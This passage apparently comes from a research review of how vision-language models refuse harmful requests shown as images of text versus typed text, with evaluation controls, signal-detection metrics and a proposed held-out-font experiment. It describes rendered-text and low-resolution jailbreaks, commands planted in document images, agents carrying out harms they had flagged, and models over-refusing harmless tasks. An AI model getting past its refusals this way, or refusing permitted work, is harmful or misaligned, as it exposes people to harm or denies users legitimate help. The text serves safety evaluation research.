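The same sentence was much less effective on screen than in the typed instruction. This is some of the most direct evidence that models give less weight to rendered words, although the typed version may also have worked better because a user who passes on a warning seems more concerned about it.

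Reading failures can't account for most of the harm. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the relevant pages and asked about them, the models correctly reported the recorded fact about the person in 84% to 95% of tasks. With reasoning on, they also recommended stopping in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. When acting as agents, they still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, more than 80% of which they had flagged when asked. P(read) and P(combine | read) in the formula at the start of this section were therefore fairly high, at least when a question prompted the model to combine the facts.

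The weakness extends beyond safety. In a matched set of tasks, the researchers replaced the danger with a limit, such as a maximum price, shown only on screen. The original DeepSeek model broke the limit in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning. The rates for the corresponding dangers were 82.3% and 52.6%. Agents seem to act too little on what they read on earlier screens, whether or not it concerns safety.

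The proprietary models Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did much better, carrying out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. This was partly because they completed fewer tasks overall. They completed between 24.2% and 83.6% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and its settings, while the general-purpose open and flagship models completed at least 91.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions and completed 78.4% of the harmless tasks, but it stopped unnecessarily in most of the others.

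## What paired typed and rendered tests can show

A paired evaluation gives a model the same requests in typed and rendered form and compares its behaviour on each one. If the model refuses 90% of the typed requests and 75% of the rendered ones, the difference may not come from the lettering alone, because other things usually change with it. The rendered version adds an image and a typed instruction to go with it. The model may misread the words, or it may refuse more or less of everything in that format, including harmless requests. The judge may also make more mistakes on responses to one form than the other.

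### An image with nothing in it

Merely attaching an image can greatly change how often a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested 17 open VLMs, five of them with reasoning mode both off and on, for a total of 22 settings. The researchers took 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones from the OR-Bench benchmark. They sent each as typed text, first alone and then with a plain white image that the request never mentioned. Another open model, Gemma-4-31B, judged which responses were refusals.

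The white image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on the harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%. For a version of LLaVA-1.5 called "Clean", it lowered the refusal rate on the harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%. In a typed-versus-rendered test, either change would have looked like an effect of the lettering.

The refusal rate on harmful requests can't show by itself what has changed. It may rise because the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the model has become readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities. It needs H, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of harmless ones that it refuses:

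d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. The threshold, c, measures how much it takes to make the model refuse, so a lower c means more refusals.

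| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Lower threshold | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Higher sensitivity | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Both changes raise refusals of harmful requests from 84% to 93%, so only the refusal rates on harmless requests can distinguish them. The change in Gemma-3-12B almost exactly matches the middle row. With the white image, its refusals rose from 76.9% to 92.5% on harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% on harmless ones. Its sensitivity stayed at about 2.4 while its threshold fell from 0.48 to −0.21. If the test had included only harmful requests, the image would have seemed to make Gemma better at recognising harm.

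The threshold changed clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. In 14 settings, results for both sets of requests changed clearly, always in the same direction as each other. Sensitivity fell clearly in eight settings and rose in three, but the threshold usually changed more.

The image's content hardly mattered. One fixed photograph shifted the threshold about as much as the white image did, with a correlation of 0.97 across the settings. Extra length explains part of the effect in some models. Neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image moved the threshold about as far or farther in 4 of the 15 settings where the researchers could compare them, including Gemma-3-12B. In the other 11, the filler moved the threshold much less or in the opposite direction.

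The image seems to act on the final decision to refuse. In most of the models, the image came after the request, and because these models process their input from left to right, it could not have altered how they processed the request itself, yet refusals still changed. When the researchers stopped later positions from drawing on the image, the fall in MiMo-VL-7B-RL's refusals disappeared, and so did 27 points of a 36-point rise in Qwen3-VL-8B's. When they added the image's average effect on Qwen's internal activity to harmless requests that had no image, refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size did not raise them. It is still unclear why the image makes some models stricter and others looser.

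The paper goes a little too far in saying these results show that Li and colleagues were wrong to conclude that refusal depends mainly on the typed query. Li and colleagues used only firmly refused requests, and a moderate shift in the refusal threshold changes few decisions on those. OR-Bench's harmless requests are much closer to the threshold, so an image can decide many of them even if the typed words still matter most. The blank-image results also come from open models and one English benchmark, and the researchers did not check whether the answers to harmful requests were harmful.

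### The control this calls for

Tests should therefore compare rendered requests with typed requests that come with a blank image. Li and colleagues included this control, so their figures show how much it can matter. The gaps in this table are the refusal rate for typed requests minus the rate for plain rendered ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Typed, no image | Typed, blank image | Rendered | Gap without control | Gap with control |
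|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% | 17.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | −5.0 | −1.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B seem about equally affected by rendering when the control is left out. Adding it shrinks the gap between typed and rendered results by nearly half for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gap grows by three-quarters for Qwen3-VL-2B, because any image makes that model more likely to refuse.

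The same problem affects the 19-point gap between typed and rendered requests that Yousaf and colleagues found for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, because their typed requests had no image. In the blank-image study, adding a blank white image cut the same model's refusals of harmful requests by 19.7 points with reasoning on and 24.3 with it off. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the similar sizes may be a coincidence, but the presence of an image could account for the whole gap.

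The white image also raised a VLGuard-trained model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 56.8% to 71.9%. Ding and colleagues had found a similar effect in other models.

### The instruction beside the image

A picture of a request usually comes with a typed instruction, and which instruction is used can matter more than anything else, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B in the tests by Li and colleagues. Instructions seem to affect the threshold more than sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 text models on the same harmful and harmless requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The average threshold was 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models differed in the same direction.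 Effects on sensitivity were smaller and varied from model to model. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual results are rough.

The difference between those two kinds of prompt, 0.25, is smaller than the average shift of 0.42, in either direction, caused by a white image. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differed, but it suggests that an unmentioned blank image can matter as much as an explicit instruction about refusing.

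Four conditions are enough to separate the image, the instruction and the rendering:

| Condition | Typed part | Image |
|---|---|---|
| A | The request | None |
| B | The request | Blank |
| C | A neutral instruction, then the request | Blank |
| D | The same neutral instruction | The request |

If R is the refusal rate in each condition, the total difference splits into three parts:

R(D) − R(A) = [R(B) − R(A)] + [R(C) − R(B)] + [R(D) − R(C)]

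The bracketed terms are the effects of adding an image, adding the instruction, and moving the words into the image. Most published comparisons report only the total.

### Whether the model read the words

Conditions C and D still differ in how easily the model can read the request. Song and colleagues measured both reading accuracy and harmful answers by rendering 770 harmful requests, each inside a role-play scenario, at resolutions from very low to very high. At the lowest resolutions, the models could neither read the requests nor answer them. At intermediate resolutions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed 92.0% of the characters correctly and gave harmful answers to 42.9% of the requests, but to none when the requests were typed. At high resolutions, harmful answers became rare again in most models.

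This is good evidence that a degraded image can weaken refusal without making the text unreadable. But the researchers report each model's results at the resolution where it did worst, and the transcription scores are averages. Claude got about 11% of the words wrong, which could mean that a few pages were illegible or that it misread a word or two on nearly every page. Matching each transcript to the response for the same request would show which.

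Liu and colleagues used two stricter checks when they studied commands planted in documents. They limited one comparison to the 46 documents whose questions Qwen3-VL-8B had answered perfectly from both the typed text and the image. The model still obeyed a command to add a marker to its answer 72.39% of the time when the document was typed and 3.37% when it was an image. They also tested typed transcripts of the pages, and Qwen obeyed the commands in these far more often than those in the page images. The same checks would work for refusal. If a model refuses a request in its own transcript of a page but answers the same request on the page, misreading can't be the reason.

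A model may refuse to transcribe harmful text that it can read. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts such refusals as reading failures in its transcription scores. In a refusal test, that rule would discard some requests that the model had read and recognised as harmful. Testers should therefore record refusals to transcribe separately, and can use harmless text in the same style to check whether the model can read that style.

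### Errors by the judge

Even a good judge can create a false gap if it makes different mistakes on the two kinds of response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. On average, the measured rate is

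measured ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge's labels give rates of 60% for one system (t = 90%, f = 30%) and 46% for the other (t = 76%, f = 16%). Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, so the researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and method. A rendered test needs separate error rates for typed and rendered requests.

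Responses to rendered requests are likely to cause such errors because they more often describe or copy out the text. Translated requests have a similar problem. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to three text models in four less widely used languages. The attack success rate was 96.0% when every response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Checking only for refusal phrases would also count it as a success if a model transcribed a picture of a harmful request.

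### Refusing more of everything

A model may refuse more in one format without being better at recognising harm there. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on both safety and over-refusal. Their safety set has 1,087 pairs of an image and a question that seem harmless separately but are unsafe together. Their over-refusal set has 296 pairs in which the image shows that alarming words are innocent, as in a question about assassinating a video game character. They also tested 13 of the models on typed versions, in which Gemini had rewritten each pair as a single sentence.

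Twelve of the 13 models gave fewer safe responses to the image-and-text version than to the typed one. The average drop was 6.8 points, and the largest was 13.8. This gap gives little evidence about the effect of lettering, because most of the images show scenes instead of written requests. The typed version also states a connection that the model would otherwise have to infer, so its more explicit wording may explain as much of the gap as the missing image does.

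The paper also reports that models refuse harmless requests more often when an image is present. Those figures are less reliable, because nine of the 13 models score differently in the comparison than in the main results. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answers 84.1% of the harmless requests in one table and 63.1% in the other.

The main results still help separate threshold from sensitivity. This table applies the formulas for d′ and c, treating every safe response as a refusal, which is only roughly true.

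| Model | Safe responses, unsafe pairs | Answers, harmless pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best safety score in the study and Ovis2.5-9B the worst, but by this estimate they separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well. Qwen scores higher because it refuses more requests overall. Gemini 3 Pro has a slightly lower safety score than Qwen but, by the same estimate, separates the two kinds of request much better. Ranking the models only by how often they refuse harmful requests would not show how well they make this distinction.

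### A test with styles held out

With these controls in place, an experimenter could run the missing style-held-out test. It might go as follows:

1. Take an open model and measure its refusals in every style before any further training.
2. Train one copy to refuse harmful requests in a few styles, such as plain serif, sans-serif and monospaced type, and to answer harmless text in the same styles. Train another copy without the harmless rendered text, and a third on typed versions of all the requests.
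3. Test every copy on new requests in the training styles, in held-out styles such as brush script and handwriting, and as typed text with a blank image. Pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and length.
4. Collect transcripts separately, and compare refusals on requests that the model read correctly in both styles. Using the same requests matters, because the ones that survive in a difficult font may be shorter or simpler than the rest.
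5. Repeat the experiment with different styles held out, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual font.

The views predict different results:

| View | Harmful requests read correctly in a held-out style | Harmless text in a training style | Requests the model misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal follows meaning | Refuses as often as in the training styles | Answers normally | Explain any fall in overall refusals |
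| Refusal follows surface cues | Refuses less often | Over-refuses, if the look alone is enough | Too few to explain the fall |
| Apparent safety is failure to read | Gives many more harmful answers than the overall rate suggests | No particular prediction | Explain most of the low rate of harmful answers |

The copy trained without harmless rendered text is the most likely to rely on surface cues. If only that copy fails in new fonts, the remedy is better-balanced data. If both copies trained on rendered text fail, balancing the data isn't enough. Testing the copy trained only on typed requests shows whether the model needed rendered examples.

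One number can summarise how well refusal carries over:

transfer = (gain in held-out styles) / (gain in training styles)

If training raises refusals from 40% to 90% in the training styles and from 40% to 80% in the held-out ones, the transfer is 40/50, or 0.8. Transfer should be reported with sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c), because a model that had learned to refuse every picture of text would also have a transfer close to 1. Its threshold would fall in every style, while its sensitivity would stay the same or get worse.

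### Counting the pairs

Pairing also makes the statistics more precise. In this invented example, a model receives 500 harmful requests in both forms.

| | Refuses rendered version | Does not refuse rendered version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses typed version | 360 | 40 |
| Does not refuse typed version | 15 | 85 |

The model refuses 400 typed requests and 375 rendered ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Only the 55 pairs with different outcomes carry information about the gap. If the form made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and one would expect about 27 or 28 on each. McNemar's test measures how far the split of 40 to 15 departs from that:

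(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 8 points. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 500 requests, the difference would have fallen just short of significance at the usual 5% level, because variation between the requests would have added noise.

The test shows whether the two conditions differ, but not why. Its result also depends on how the experimenter chose the requests. Suppose a model refuses certain borderline requests half the time, whether they are typed or rendered. If the experimenter keeps only those it refused when typed, the typed refusal rate is 100% by construction and the rendered rate will be about 50%, even though rendering has no effect. Yin and colleagues' figure for refusals that persist when an image is added has this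 weakness, and Li and colleagues' selection of firmly refused requests may have a milder version of it.

Random variation between runs can also make a typed and rendered pair disagree. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, at an ordinary randomness setting. Their stricter judge had found no harmful answers with one try per request, but with 100 tries it found at least one for half the requests. Running the typed condition twice shows how many pairs disagree when the prompts are the same.

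The view that refusal follows meaning predicts no difference between legible styles. A non-significant result doesn't establish that, because a small study could miss a large effect. The experimenter should decide beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, say 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within 3 points of zero. With 500 pairs, of which 20 are refused only in one style and 20 only in the other, the interval would extend about 2.5 points on either side of zero, which is just narrow enough.

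### Secret training data

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows which styles the safety training included. For most widely used models, nobody outside the developer knows this. The developer may have rendered its refusal examples in hundreds of fonts, with random rotation and noise, or in only one. If the model refuses a request in brush script, it may have generalised from plain type or it may have trained on brush script. A failure is no easier to interpret, since the model could have seen the style and learned it badly. Releasing the model's weights doesn't solve this, because the weights don't list the training examples.

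A typeface drawn after the model's release would be new, but it might closely resemble many older ones. Training an open model on known data is better, although its earlier safety training may still be secret. The held-out test therefore measures every style before and after training, and only the change counts as an effect of the new examples.

Developers could clear up much of this in their system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and safety. The safety summaries in Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 cover usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The Mythos 5.1 summary also separates single requests from longer conversations. That model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results don't show whether a model treats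 typed and handwritten versions of a request the same way. A limited search found no refusal rates by rendering style for 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though the full cards may contain some. Even without the data itself, a list of the styles used in safety training would help outside researchers choose unseen fonts and layouts to test.
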